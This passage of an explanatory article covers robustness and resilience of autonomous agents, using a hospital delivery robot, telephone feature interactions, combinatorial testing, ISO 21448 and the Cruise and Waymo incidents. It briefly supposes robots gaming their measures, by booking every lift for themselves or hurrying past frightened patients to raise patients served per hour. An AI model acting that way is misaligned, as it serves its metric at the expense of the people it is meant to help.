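# Robustness and resilience of autonomous agents among people and other agents in unanticipated situations

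## What do robustness and resilience mean for an agent among other agents?

An autonomous agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal without step-by-step instruction. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots, trading programs and language-model assistants that run errands online. Designers build and test an agent for the conditions they expect, and many agents do well in those conditions. It is harder to know how an agent will behave when familiar conditions, people and other software combine in a way nobody designed or tested for. Such a combination is unanticipated even if somebody foresaw each element separately.

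Robustness is the ability to keep performance within stated limits under a stated range of disturbances. Resilience is the ability to limit the loss, recover and adapt after a disruption, including one that nobody foresaw. Control engineers, ecologists and safety researchers used both words long before AI researchers did, but disagreed on their meanings.

### A delivery robot in a hospital

An invented example helps explain the terms. A hospital runs a robot that carries medicines and blood samples between the wards, the pharmacy and the laboratory. It drives along corridors that nurses, porters and visitors also use. It has no arm to press a lift button, so it books lifts by sending messages to separate software. Another company wrote that software, which also serves people who press the buttons. The hospital wants no collisions and wants each delivery to arrive within twenty minutes.

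The robot is an agent, and so is the lift software, which monitors the lifts and the requests and chooses which lift goes where. The lift software is a virtual agent, like a trading program or a language-model assistant. The robot's partners are the other agents, human or virtual, whose actions affect the outcome. They include the lift agent, the nurses and the visitors. Partners need not intend to help, so the term covers a visitor who stands in front of the lift looking at his phone as well as a porter who holds the door open.

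A situation is the state of the environment together with who is present and how they behave. The third-floor corridor with a wet floor and two regular nurses is therefore a different situation from the same wet corridor with two agency nurses who have never seen the robot. A disruption is an event that pushes performance below its normal level, such as a worn wheel motor, a closed corridor or a lift agent that starts cancelling bookings. A power cut that delays no delivery is not a disruption for the robot, even if it disrupts other people's work.

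The hospital's engineers have planned for fire drills, crowded visiting hours and slow replies from the lift agent. Suppose a drill starts during visiting hours. The lifts go to the ground floor and stay there, and visitors crowd into the lobby on their way to the stairs. The lift agent keeps confirming bookings because its programmers left drills to the building's alarm system, so the robot waits in the middle of the crowd for a lift that isn't coming. Nobody planned for this combination of events, although someone had anticipated each of them.

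### How partners differ from weather and sensor noise

Wet floors and faulty sensors disturb the robot too, but an engineer can treat them statistically. She can measure how often the laser scanner misreads a glass door, and that rate will stay much the same whatever the robot does next. Prorok, Malencia and colleagues (2021) observe in *Beyond Robustness*, a survey of research on robot teams, that robust methods rely on models of uncertainty and of adversaries, and that researchers often show them to work only while disturbances stay within bounds. That may be good enough for a scanner, but it is much less reliable for partners, whose behavior may change in response to the robot.

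Partners react to the agent. If the robot slows down whenever somebody comes near, visitors cut in front of it, and the traffic around it soon differs from what the engineers measured before it arrived. Partners also learn. After a month the nurses have found out that the robot always gives way, and they push beds through junctions without looking, so data from the first week no longer describe their behaviour. If the robot books lifts early as a precaution and then cancels half its bookings, a lift agent that adjusts to past use may start to put the robot's requests last.

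People have expectations too, and the nurses rely on the robot to keep to the left-hand wall. A software update that sends it down the middle may shorten every trip in simulation but still cause near-misses with people who expect it at the wall, in which case the robot is the source of the disruption. Finally, the hospital can replace a partner, for example with new lift software that runs on a language model and negotiates in natural language. The corridors and sensors are unchanged, but the robot now depends on a kind of partner that did not exist when the robot was tested.

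*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, similarly sorts disruptions into changes in the environment, which test whether agents can sustain the remaining resources, and outside social influences, which test whether they can make new plans. *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems".

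### Robustness without resilience, and the reverse

A claim of robustness has definite content only if it specifies a set of disturbances. *Aligning Different Schools of Thought on Resilience of Complex Systems and Networks* (Yu, Rao and colleagues, 2016) describes robustness in control theory as the sensitivity of performance to a well-defined set of disturbances, whose frequency and intensity analysts have anticipated. According to Prorok and colleagues, a robust team of robots withstands disturbances without changing its structure, whereas a resilient one reorganises itself to deal with disturbances that nobody modelled.

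The hospital robot could be built in two versions. Engineers gave the first generous margins, so it meets its twenty-minute limit even with forty people in the corridor, a slippery floor and lift replies that come two minutes late. One morning, a software update makes the lift send a new reply, "confirmed, subject to change". The robot has no rule for it and stays in the lobby until a technician arrives in the afternoon. This version is robust against all the disturbances its engineers planned for, but it has no resilience.

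The other version is resilient but not robust. It runs late whenever the corridor is busy, and a noisy scanner makes it stop and start all day. But when it gets stuck, it backs out, tries another lift, or asks a passing porter for help through its loudspeaker. Within ten minutes it is delivering again at its usual mediocre pace, almost regardless of what went wrong.

Researchers have seen both patterns in trained agents. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines teams of agents that learned by trial and error. Some recovered well from a variety of starting states, including those an attack had left them in, but failed under persistent trouble such as noisy observations or an external force. Others performed reliably under continuous uncertainty but could not recover from unusual starting states, often because their training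 had included few of them. The researchers found evidence that both failures occur because agents fail to tell apart situations that look alike but call for slightly different responses. For example, a lobby full of visitors may look identical to one full of evacuees on a laser scan.

That work distinguishes robustness from resilience by whether trouble comes as steady pressure or as a bad starting point, regardless of whether anyone foresaw it. It therefore supports the claim that an agent can have one without the other, but provides less evidence about unanticipated situations.

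The size of a loss is also a poor guide to the speed of recovery. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) studies an AI agent managing congestion on a power grid and compares the disturbed grid at each step with the same grid in an undisturbed run. In one episode, a large deviation around step 380 disappeared within about 20 steps, while a smaller one after step 510 took around 200 steps to fade almost completely. One episode cannot show how common this is, but it does show that a smaller loss doesn't guarantee a faster recovery.

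There is reason to doubt that more robustness always means less need for resilience. Prorok and colleagues cite a result from control theory for a simple feedback loop, where any attempt to reduce error in one range of frequencies increases it in another. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle have argued more broadly that systems which cope very well with the disturbances their designers anticipated tend to be fragile to others. Yu and colleagues warn that relying on robustness alone can lead to catastrophic failure when another type of hazard occurs at the same time. The hospital robot, for example, might get its generous corridor margins by booking lifts on a tight schedule. It would then cope better with crowds but worse with an erratic lift agent.

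### Woods's four uses of "resilience"

Resilience engineering is the study of how organisations and technical systems cope with surprise. David Woods's *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future* (2015) groups the many uses of the word "resilience" around four ideas: rebound, robustness, graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability. Eisenberg's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* matches each idea to equipment on a power grid. The table shows his examples alongside the hospital robot.

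| Use of "resilience" | Meaning | Power grid (Eisenberg) | Hospital robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Return to the previous level after a shock | Mobile crews that quickly fix failed equipment | Normal deliveries resume ten minutes after a lift breaks down |
| Robustness | Handling disruptions that designers have modelled well | Composite poles that survive disasters | Deliveries stay on time in any crowd of up to forty people |
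| Graceful extensibility | Stretching performance when a surprise challenges the system's limits | Backup generators during a blackout | With no lift available and no known cause, the robot serves its own floor and hands urgent samples to porters |
| Sustained adaptability | Keeping the ability to adapt to future surprises as conditions change | Microgrids that support new functions | Over the years, staff can revise the robot's rules and software as its partners change |

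Of the four concepts, only graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability are specifically about responding to surprise. Robustness concerns disruptions that designers have anticipated. Rebound can follow either kind of disruption, since a robot can recover from a breakdown that its engineers rehearsed or from one they never imagined. Resilience, as defined at the outset, includes rebound, graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability, while robustness is a separate property.

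Woods's *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* contrasts a system that can extend itself past its limits with a brittle one, whose performance collapses when events push it beyond them. Woods describes these surprising events as failures of the model, not simply as events of low probability. Sixty people in a hospital corridor planned for forty is an extreme value of something the engineers did model. The model fails when the hospital turns the corridor into a temporary ward and the robot's map still marks it as a place to drive through. A system needs some spare capacity to handle such a surprise, and Woods's theory of graceful extensibility is largely about where that capacity comes from and how systems use it up.

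The capacity also has to exist before it is needed. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, gives the example of space shuttle mission control staff, who built up a general skill at handling anomalies while expecting the next one to differ from all those they had practised. A good record is weak evidence of such a skill. Woods (2022), in slides also titled *Resilience is a Verb*, notes that a system can be reliable and brittle at once. For example, a robot may have delivered on time for a year only because nothing unexpected happened.

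The four can conflict. Eisenberg points out that composite poles are stronger than wooden ones but cost more and make quick recovery harder when they fail. The hospital would face the same tradeoff with a sealed drive unit that only the manufacturer can open.

Researchers have begun to apply Woods's vocabulary directly to AI agents. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) reports measures of rebound and graceful extensibility for agents that act through a body, and plots graceful extensibility as a curve of performance against rising stress. The curve distinguishes a gentle decline from a sudden collapse. It is less clear whether it captures graceful extensibility in Woods's full sense, because the experimenters chose the scale of stress in advance, so an increase in that stress is not quite a surprise.

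### The same words in other hands

None of this usage is standard. *System Resilience*, a handbook article for systems engineers by Brtis, Cureton and colleagues, dates the arrival of "resilience" in systems engineering to around 2006 and reports a "proliferation of alternative definitions" since. *Resilience and Antifragility of Autonomous Systems*, Burton, Calinescu and Mirandola's report of a 2024 research seminar, still lists agreement on terminology among the work to be done. The seminar also discussed antifragility, a system's ability to improve its own resilience while it runs, which a system can have without yet being resilient.

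Some authors define resilience more broadly than robustness. In *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering*, Hollnagel (2009) counts a system as resilient if it can adjust before, during or after a disturbance and keep performing under continuous stress, which covers much of what others call robustness. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), which compares groups of people with groups of language-model agents, describes resilience as going "beyond robustness, which merely resists change without reorganization".

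Others treat resilience as a kind of robustness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides robustness into three parts: tolerance of faults in the surrounding software, of harmless changes in the operating environment, and of reworded instructions. The first "measures resilience to infrastructure failures", for example by checking whether an agent retries or switches to a simpler fallback behaviour after a tool times out. Woods would probably call some of this rebound. The AI Act likewise puts its resilience requirement in an article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

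Ecologists have argued over whether to measure resilience by how large a disturbance a system can take and still persist, or by how well it resists disturbance and how fast it recovers. The choice can change which system counts as more resilient. A robot that always recovers but needs a day ranks higher on the first measure, while one that recovers from small faults in a minute but never from large ones ranks higher on the second.

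Yu and colleagues partly connect the schools' terms by distinguishing specified resilience from general resilience. Specified resilience concerns particular functions and a well-defined set of disturbances, and is close to robustness as long as the system stays near its normal state. General resilience concerns disturbances of all kinds, expected or not. A manufacturer that calls its robot resilient because it resends a booking after a time-out is claiming a fairly small part of specified resilience. Listing the disturbances a system can handle describes its abilities better than calling it resilient.

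### Whose resilience, to what, and by which measure

*From Metaphor to Measurement*, a 2001 paper by the ecologists Carpenter, Walker and colleagues, says that anyone assessing resilience must specify resilience "of what to what". For agents, the measure of performance is also worth specifying, because resilience is neither good nor bad in itself. The paper mentions polluted water supplies and dictatorships as states that can be highly resilient. A hospital robot that responded to every delay by booking all the lifts for itself would have very resilient delivery times, but patients would be left waiting for a lift to the operating theatre.

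Burton and colleagues describe a seminar group that faced this problem with a robot that monitors and interacts with patients in an emergency department's waiting room. To keep the discussion concrete, the group chose one measure from many, patients served per hour. A robot judged only on that measure would score better by hurrying past a frightened patient. Another group at the same seminar assessed risk and usefulness separately. Its baseline was a system that stays within its safety limit after a disruption but loses all its usefulness. Doing nothing is safe in only some applications. A delivery robot that stops in a side corridor fails to deliver but harms nobody, while one that stops across the door of the resuscitation room creates a danger.

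An assessment of resilience also depends on the period it covers. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that iron axes probably helped early farming societies persist for a time, since people could clear more forest and grow more food. Once too little forest remained, the soil lost its fertility and the gain turned into a loss. Similarly, a robot that avoids a crowded lobby by cutting through a ward gets back on schedule that afternoon, but it may annoy the nurses so much that by spring they keep the doors shut. A week-long evaluation would record only the recovery.

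Carpenter and colleagues also describe resilience that depends on outside help. A region can get through a drought because the state sends supplies, but if many regions depend on the same help, the state's own resilience comes into doubt. Suppose nurses free the hospital robot from some corner ten times a day, and its log records ten recoveries. Whether these count as the robot's resilience depends on whether it was designed to ask for help, and on whether anyone counts the nurses' time against its performance. Helping one robot may take little of that time, but helping thirty takes a significant amount when they all call on the same four nurses during a busy night.

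### One agent and its group

Resilience can belong to a single agent, a team of agents, or a whole organisation including its staff, and a finding at one level does not carry over to another. For example, Burton and colleagues note that one may want both an autonomous car and its entire fleet to be resilient, and that these are separate requirements.

A group can be more resilient than its members. Prorok and colleagues suggest that only networks of agents might achieve resilience, because their members can differ, overlap and stand in for one another. Six cheap delivery robots that each break down once a week may serve a hospital better than one excellent machine, provided the working robots take over from the broken ones. Failures among the parts can also strengthen the whole. Yu and colleagues give the example of a city where periodic failures in district water supplies lead to pipe repairs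 that make the whole city better able to withstand a major failure.

An agent can also make things worse for the others. Prorok and colleagues note that the failure of one robot may cascade and undermine the performance of an entire team. Harm can also occur when nothing has failed. Woods describes roles in an organisation that act in ways that are "locally adaptive, but globally maladaptive", each working hard at its own goals and making the others' goals harder to achieve. If six robots each respond to a late lift by booking two more, each has adapted sensibly from its own position, but together they have made the lifts later for everyone.

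For this reason some researchers define resilience for the group. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (2024) ties it to the joint welfare of a collective of humans, machines or both. In a common kind of recovery, the robot stalls and a nurse carries the sample to the laboratory herself. If it arrives within the hospital's twenty-minute limit, the group would count as resilient under this definition, even though the robot did not complete the delivery.

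## Why can the situations an agent will meet not all be listed in advance?

After the fire drill that left the robot waiting in a crowd for a lift, the hospital's engineers could add "drill during visiting hours" to their test cases, but that would cover only one combination of circumstances. To rule out surprises, they would need to list every situation the robot will ever meet. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) say plainly that the engineer of a self-driving car or a hospital delivery robot could not predict them all.

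### Three ways to miss a situation

Engineers may know every factor in a situation but never consider them together. The drill during visiting hours was one such combination. Marron and colleagues point out that the people, systems and variables around an autonomous system combine in exponentially many ways, too many for the best testing tools to analyse.

Sometimes a factor is missing from the list altogether. Suppose the children's ward holds a party, and foil balloons drift down the corridor at the height of the robot's laser scanner. If no engineer thought of balloons, no combination of the listed conditions includes them. Marron and colleagues say factors can be missing because people invent new objects and systems after the robot is in service, or because a successful product ends up in places its developers have never seen.

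Finally, engineers may foresee an event but dismiss it as too rare to matter. According to Marron and colleagues, developers sometimes leave out less likely events to save time and money, and rely on something else, such as help from people nearby, to handle them. This is often reasonable, but it depends on an estimate of rarity that can easily be wrong. An event that one robot meets once in fifty years will happen about twenty times a year in a fleet of a thousand. Estimates can also be wrong because events are linked. If visitors are in the building for four hours a day, a monthly drill held at a random time would coincide with them about twice a year. If the safety officer always holds the drill at three in the afternoon, during visiting hours, it coincides with them twelve times a year.

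The remedies differ too. Faster computers let engineers check more combinations but don't help them find a factor they missed, which they might learn about by spending an afternoon with the porters. Discounted events need better figures. Malicious attacks, which Marron and colleagues also list, worsen all three problems, because attackers look for whatever the developers left out. They can deliberately create a combination that would almost never occur by chance.

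### Counting the robot's situations

Suppose the engineers describe each delivery by ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the floor is wet, whether a drill is under way and whether the battery is low. Each condition doubles the number of combinations, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them.

The number of situations grows further with three partners: the lift agent, a nurse and a visitor. The lift agent might send a lift on time, send it late, cancel the booking, confirm the booking but send nothing, or fail to reply. If the nurse and the visitor also have five possible behaviours each, the partners can behave in 5³ = 125 ways, and the total rises to 1,024 × 125 = 128,000.

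Many of these combinations are harmless and some are impossible. Even so, one robot that tried each of them once, at twenty minutes per delivery, would drive day and night for almost five years. A simulator could get through all 128,000 quickly, but each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number. Another twenty would bring it to about 134 billion, and thirty conditions is still a very short description of a hospital.

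The count also leaves out the order and timing of events during a delivery. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes influenced by actions and events (quoted in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, 2023). Order matters in a hospital too, because a robot that enters the lift just before the alarm has a different problem from one that is still in the lobby. In one of the 128,000 combinations, a drill, a spill and a network failure all begin during the delivery. They can begin in six different orders, and if each can begin in any of the twenty minutes, that combination alone has 20³ = 8,000 possible timings.

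An agent that remembers or learns may also respond differently to the same events depending on what happened to it earlier. Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, notes that testers who see only inputs and outputs can test a system exhaustively only if it has no memory and a finite set of possible inputs. For systems in general, a test case is a sequence of inputs that can be any length, so a list of all the cases would never end.

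### How partners keep the list open

The situations that involve an agent's partners change while engineers are listing them. Length is a separate problem, because a list that was only very long could in principle be finished with enough money.

The nurse's five behaviours came from watching nurses who had never worked with the robot. Nurses later developed a sixth because of the robot, which was to push beds through junctions without looking. The engineers can add this to the list and program the robot not to give way at junctions. Nurses may then start to wave it through, shout at it, or send it down another corridor. Each correction to the agent can therefore make part of the list out of date, and the engineers cannot observe how people respond to a new version until they have worked with it for some time.

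Software partners change for other reasons as well. Marron and colleagues observe that a deployed system will meet systems built after it, and that its owners may not install the relevant updates, if there are any. Old versions therefore stay in use alongside new ones. If the robot, the lift agent and the automatic doors each have four versions in service, hospitals could be running any of 64 combinations, and the robot's manufacturer may have tested only a few. The next release of the lift agent might also do something that no robot engineer could have listed before the lift company invented it, such as asking the robot to trade its place in the queue for a faster lift later.

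### Feature interaction in telephone software

Telephone engineers ran into a similar problem decades ago. A feature, such as call forwarding or voicemail, is an addition to a basic service. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, describes an interaction as any way in which features modify or influence one another in determining the system's overall behavior. Interactions cause trouble when two features that work properly alone conflict once a customer has both.

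Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) begin *Feature Interaction*, their review of the field, with a customer who has both call waiting and call forwarding when busy. If a second call comes in during a conversation, call waiting should alert the customer and forwarding should send the call elsewhere, but the telephone cannot do both. A subtler conflict involves three people. Anna has blocked calls from her telephone to Carl, and Ben forwards his calls to Carl when he is busy. If Anna calls Ben while he is busy, either the call reaches Carl despite her block, or Ben's forwarding fails. Neither feature contains a mistake that its developers could have found by testing it alone.

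Such conflicts were common. Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, examined eight familiar telephone features, which form 28 pairs. Twenty of the pairs interacted, some in more than one way, giving 37 interactions in total. The industry had already documented these interactions, and the count excludes any that needed three features.

Timing can also cause failures. Zave describes a feature that keeps retrying a call until both telephones are free. Two colleagues trying to reach each other both switch it on. When both lines become free, the two copies of the feature call at about the same moment, block each other, wait equally long and try again. The calls keep failing although both telephones are idle between attempts. Two delivery robots that each back out of a narrow doorway and return after ten seconds could get stuck in the same way.

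Zave stresses that some interactions are useful, so forbidding them all would not help, and it is not always clear which ones are bad. Suppose Alice's calls go to Bob, and Bob's go to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary and is working at Carol's desk today, a call for Alice should go on to Carol. If Carol is Bob's secretary and Alice is borrowing Bob's office while he is on holiday, the call should ring in Bob's office. The settings are identical in both cases, so a list of settings would have to include people's reasons as well.

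Calder and colleagues report that researchers often filter out unlikely combinations before checking for conflicts, which is slow and resource-intensive. Filtering makes the work manageable, but it leaves some combinations unexamined because they were judged to be rare, and those judgments may be wrong.

Machines that share a building can interact without exchanging messages. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes a home with separate controllers for the heating, a ceiling fan and the windows, where the fan may blow the heater's warm air out of an open window. To predict the temperature, an engineer would have to know the layout of the house and the physics of the airflow as well as the three controllers. The paper quotes the requirements researcher Michael Jackson: "the physical world has no compositionality". He means that knowing how each part behaves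 alone does not tell us how the parts will behave together.

### The case for listing small combinations

Engineers do not need to test every combination of factors, however many there are, if nearly every failure depends on only a few factors at once.

Richard Kuhn and his colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, collected data on how many conditions must coincide to trigger a failure (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004, *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*). If a microwave oven fails only when its power is on high and its timer is at twenty minutes, the number is two, and tests that include every pair of settings would find the fault.

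The faults studied involved few factors. According to slides by SBA Research (2019), a research centre in Vienna, 65% of faults in medical devices involved a single factor and 96% involved one or two. Server faults were more complex, but Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, concluded that tests covering every combination of four values would detect more than 95% of the errors in the browser and server software they studied. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* brings together six studies, which also cover a NASA database, network security and an aircraft collision-avoidance module. The largest number of interacting factors in each study was between four and six.

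NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule. The rule makes the robot's list much more manageable. Among the ten conditions and three partners, there are 555 ways to choose two factors and give each a value, and 5,285 ways to choose three. Each delivery covers many of these combinations, so the number of test runs can be smaller still. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* shows a set of 13 tests that covers every three-way combination of values for ten two-valued parameters, whereas testing all combinations of the ten would take 1,024.

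The robot's trouble seems to fit the rule. It required three factors together: a drill, a crowd of visitors, and a lift agent that confirmed a booking but sent no lift. All three were on the engineers' list, so tests of every combination of three listed factors would have included this one.

### Why the rule may not hold for learning agents

NIST itself calls the evidence from the six studies "certainly not conclusive", and researchers had planted the faults in the collision-avoidance study. The studies date from 2001 to 2006 and concern ordinary software, not agents that learn. The rule could still hold for such agents, but there are specific reasons to doubt it.

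Kuhn and colleagues say that testing small combinations of factors amounts to exhaustive testing "for variables with a small set of discrete values". An oven's power setting is such a variable. But a laser scan contains thousands of distances, and a lift agent built on a language model can reply with any sentence. To apply the method, engineers must first sort these inputs into a few classes, such as "lobby crowded" and "lobby clear". A learned agent may fail because of a difference within a class. Visitors and evacuees who look alike on a laser scan would both count as "lobby crowded", although the robot should wait beside visitors and get out of evacuees' way.

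Repairs are also less dependable than in ordinary software. Kästner and colleagues discuss an image-captioning system made of three learned parts: one detects objects, one writes sentences and one ranks them. For a photograph of a teddy bear on a keyboard, the detector wrongly reported a computer. When researchers corrected its output by hand, the caption got worse, because it included a person who was not in the picture. In ordinary software, a correct repair may expose existing faults, but it should not make the system less correct. With learned parts, a combination that passed its tests may fail after an improvement elsewhere in the system, so engineers have to rerun old tests. There is often no exact specification either, which makes it hard to say what counts as a failure.

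The data may also understate how many factors must combine to cause the remaining failures. Kuhn (2012) suggests that developers may find and remove the easy faults first, leaving software with many millions of users mostly with faults that appear only when more factors coincide. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff, in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved*, found signs that complex bugs, which are hard to reproduce, involve more interacting factors than simple ones. A failure that depends on timing, the robot's memory and a nurse's expectations looks more like a complex bug than like the one in the oven.

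The rule's main limit is that it covers only combinations of factors that somebody has already listed. Ten thousand tests of wet floors, drills and cancelled bookings would not include a foil balloon. Testing small combinations first still makes sense, because they probably cause many failures, but passing those tests gives weaker assurance about a learning agent than about an oven controller.

### The four scenario areas of ISO 21448

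Carmakers have to decide when a vehicle is safe enough to sell even though their lists of possible situations are incomplete. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) sets out a procedure for this. It covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for instance because a car cannot perceive its surroundings correctly or behaves in a way people do not expect. ISO considers these causes especially relevant to machine learning.

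The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to behaviour that could cause harm. This gives four areas, which *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) lists by number. The standard does not cover hospital robots, but the same areas can apply to them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the corridor is busy, and the robot slows down | Area 2: the scanner misses a glass door, as the engineers found in a trial |
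| Unknown | Area 4: a choir sings in the foyer, and the robot would simply drive round it | Area 3: during a drill, the robot blocks visitors on their way to the stairs |

The work starts with a specification of what the vehicle should do and an analysis of what could go wrong. When developers find a hazard, they change the design or restrict where and when the function may operate, which moves the scenario from area 2 to area 1. The hospital, for example, could put tape across the glass door or keep the robot out of that corridor. Developers also search for hazards nobody has thought of, by running long test drives or varying the details of simulated scenarios. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian braking system, explains that any hazardous scenario they discover this way becomes a known one, and that they then estimate how likely the vehicle is to meet the ones still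 unknown.

The aim is to make the remaining risk low enough, not to empty area 3. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Risk also depends on how often a scenario occurs and how severe the harm is. One scenario in which the robot blocks the door of the resuscitation room may matter more than a hundred in which it scrapes a wall. Developers must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable by evaluating known scenarios directly and using statistical testing for unknown ones. They must also allow for links between events, which would catch the mistake about drills at three in the afternoon.

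A discounted event counts as known, so the developers have to evaluate its risk explicitly. Unconsidered combinations and missing factors count as unknown, and the standard offers less help with these. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of methods for generating test scenarios, notes that the standard suggests 16 ways to evaluate the remaining risk but no method for measuring how large the hazardous set is. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects that the standard assumes developers can write sufficiently complete specifications before deployment.

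The 2022 edition adds a clause requiring manufacturers to plan, before release, how they will monitor vehicles on the road. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that manufacturers may have to reconsider the risk if new hazards come to light or if assumptions about traffic rules or the environment change. This answers part of the objection, but someone is still exposed to a new hazard when it first appears.

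Monitoring matters even more when partners adapt, because a scenario can then move from one area to another. Nurses pushing a bed through a junction are a scenario in area 1 (known and not hazardous) while they look both ways. Once they stop looking, the scenario is in area 3 (unknown and hazardous) until somebody notices the change.

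## What has happened when agents met combinations nobody had planned for?

After a real incident, investigators have to work out what the engineers had foreseen, using logs, design documents and interviews. Four such inquiries give enough detail to compare. They cover a driverless taxi that hit a pedestrian, a power cut that stalled a fleet of driverless taxis, language-model agents in a laboratory study, and eighteen aviation incidents and accidents.

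### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossed Fifth Street in San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal. A human-driven Nissan struck her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on about 20 feet with her underneath it. Cruise (2024) released an investigation that it and General Motors had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. An appendix by Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructs the collision from the taxi's data.

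| Seconds before or after the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| 1.2 before | She comes off the Nissan |
| 0.8 before | She lands in the taxi's lane, at the last moment when braking could still prevent contact |
| 0.25 before | The taxi starts to brake and steer to the right |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.8 after | The taxi stops and almost immediately moves off again |
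| 3.8 after | The traction control system reacts to her body resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 after | A fault monitor orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 after | The taxi comes to rest |

Cruise's engineers had planned for both pedestrians and other cars. The taxi's sensors first detected the woman 38 seconds before the taxi hit her, and its software predicted where she and the Nissan would go. The software checked each predicted path against the taxi's own route, but it did not check whether the woman and the Nissan might collide.

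Exponent counts this as a contributing factor, though it doubts that a human driver would have done better. It estimates that drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and would then have needed just over a second to brake. Only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts. The taxi's behaviour after it hit her is harder to excuse.

Cruise had foreseen that its cars might hit people. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software's response depended on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. Both responses make sense, since a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, but a car that moves after hitting a pedestrian may injure her further.

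The software used tracking data from just before the impact to locate it. The woman was lying on the road, and the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg. The software wrongly placed her beside the taxi, classified the collision as a side impact and directed the taxi to pull over. Cruise told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in its recall report that the problem could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

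An unrelated map error also contributed. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over rule should have allowed it to stay, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop. On most trips this error would probably have done little harm.

The taxi's robustness was imperfect, but its recovery was the worse failure, because pulling over was supposed to make the situation safer. One of its cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs while she was under the car, but did not classify or track them. It finally stopped the taxi because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the fault monitor treated as a malfunction. A driver can stop and check without knowing what the car has hit, and Exponent says an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact of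 some sort and would not have driven on without investigating.

Cruise estimated afterwards that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. If such collisions happen at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in that distance was between 5% and 40%. A clean record up to that evening would therefore have been weak evidence that the danger was low. The recall covered 950 vehicles. If each drove 30,000 miles a year, the fleet would have such a collision, on average, between three times a year and once every three or four years. Cruise changed the software and said the taxi would have remained stationary with the update.

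Regulators objected both to the movement and to how Cruise reported it. NHTSA warned that moving after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, saying the company had failed to disclose a manoeuvre that "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury".

Quinn Emanuel's investigation, which Cruise commissioned, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. The staff at those briefings intended to play the full video and let officials draw their own conclusions. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. It blamed, among other things,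 poor leadership and a fixation on correcting news reports that the taxi had caused the accident. Cruise had a playbook for serious incidents, but at least one employee said colleagues abandoned it as "too manually intensive".

This evidence calls for caution because Cruise and its parent company paid for the investigation, and Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS, 2024) also points out that Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted and that the firm is known for working with defendants. The findings about what the taxi did after the impact are easier to believe because they damage Cruise. Exponent's view that a human driver could not have avoided the woman deserves more scrutiny, since it favours the client.

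### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

A car can also handle a difficulty well by itself but get stuck when hundreds of others face it too. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of driverless taxis from Alphabet's company Waymo standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

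Waymo was already familiar with dark traffic lights. The company explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat them as four-way stops, where vehicles take turns to cross. Occasionally, a car first requests a "confirmation check" that crossing is the safest choice. Waymo does not say who answers these requests, but the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reports that a human does.

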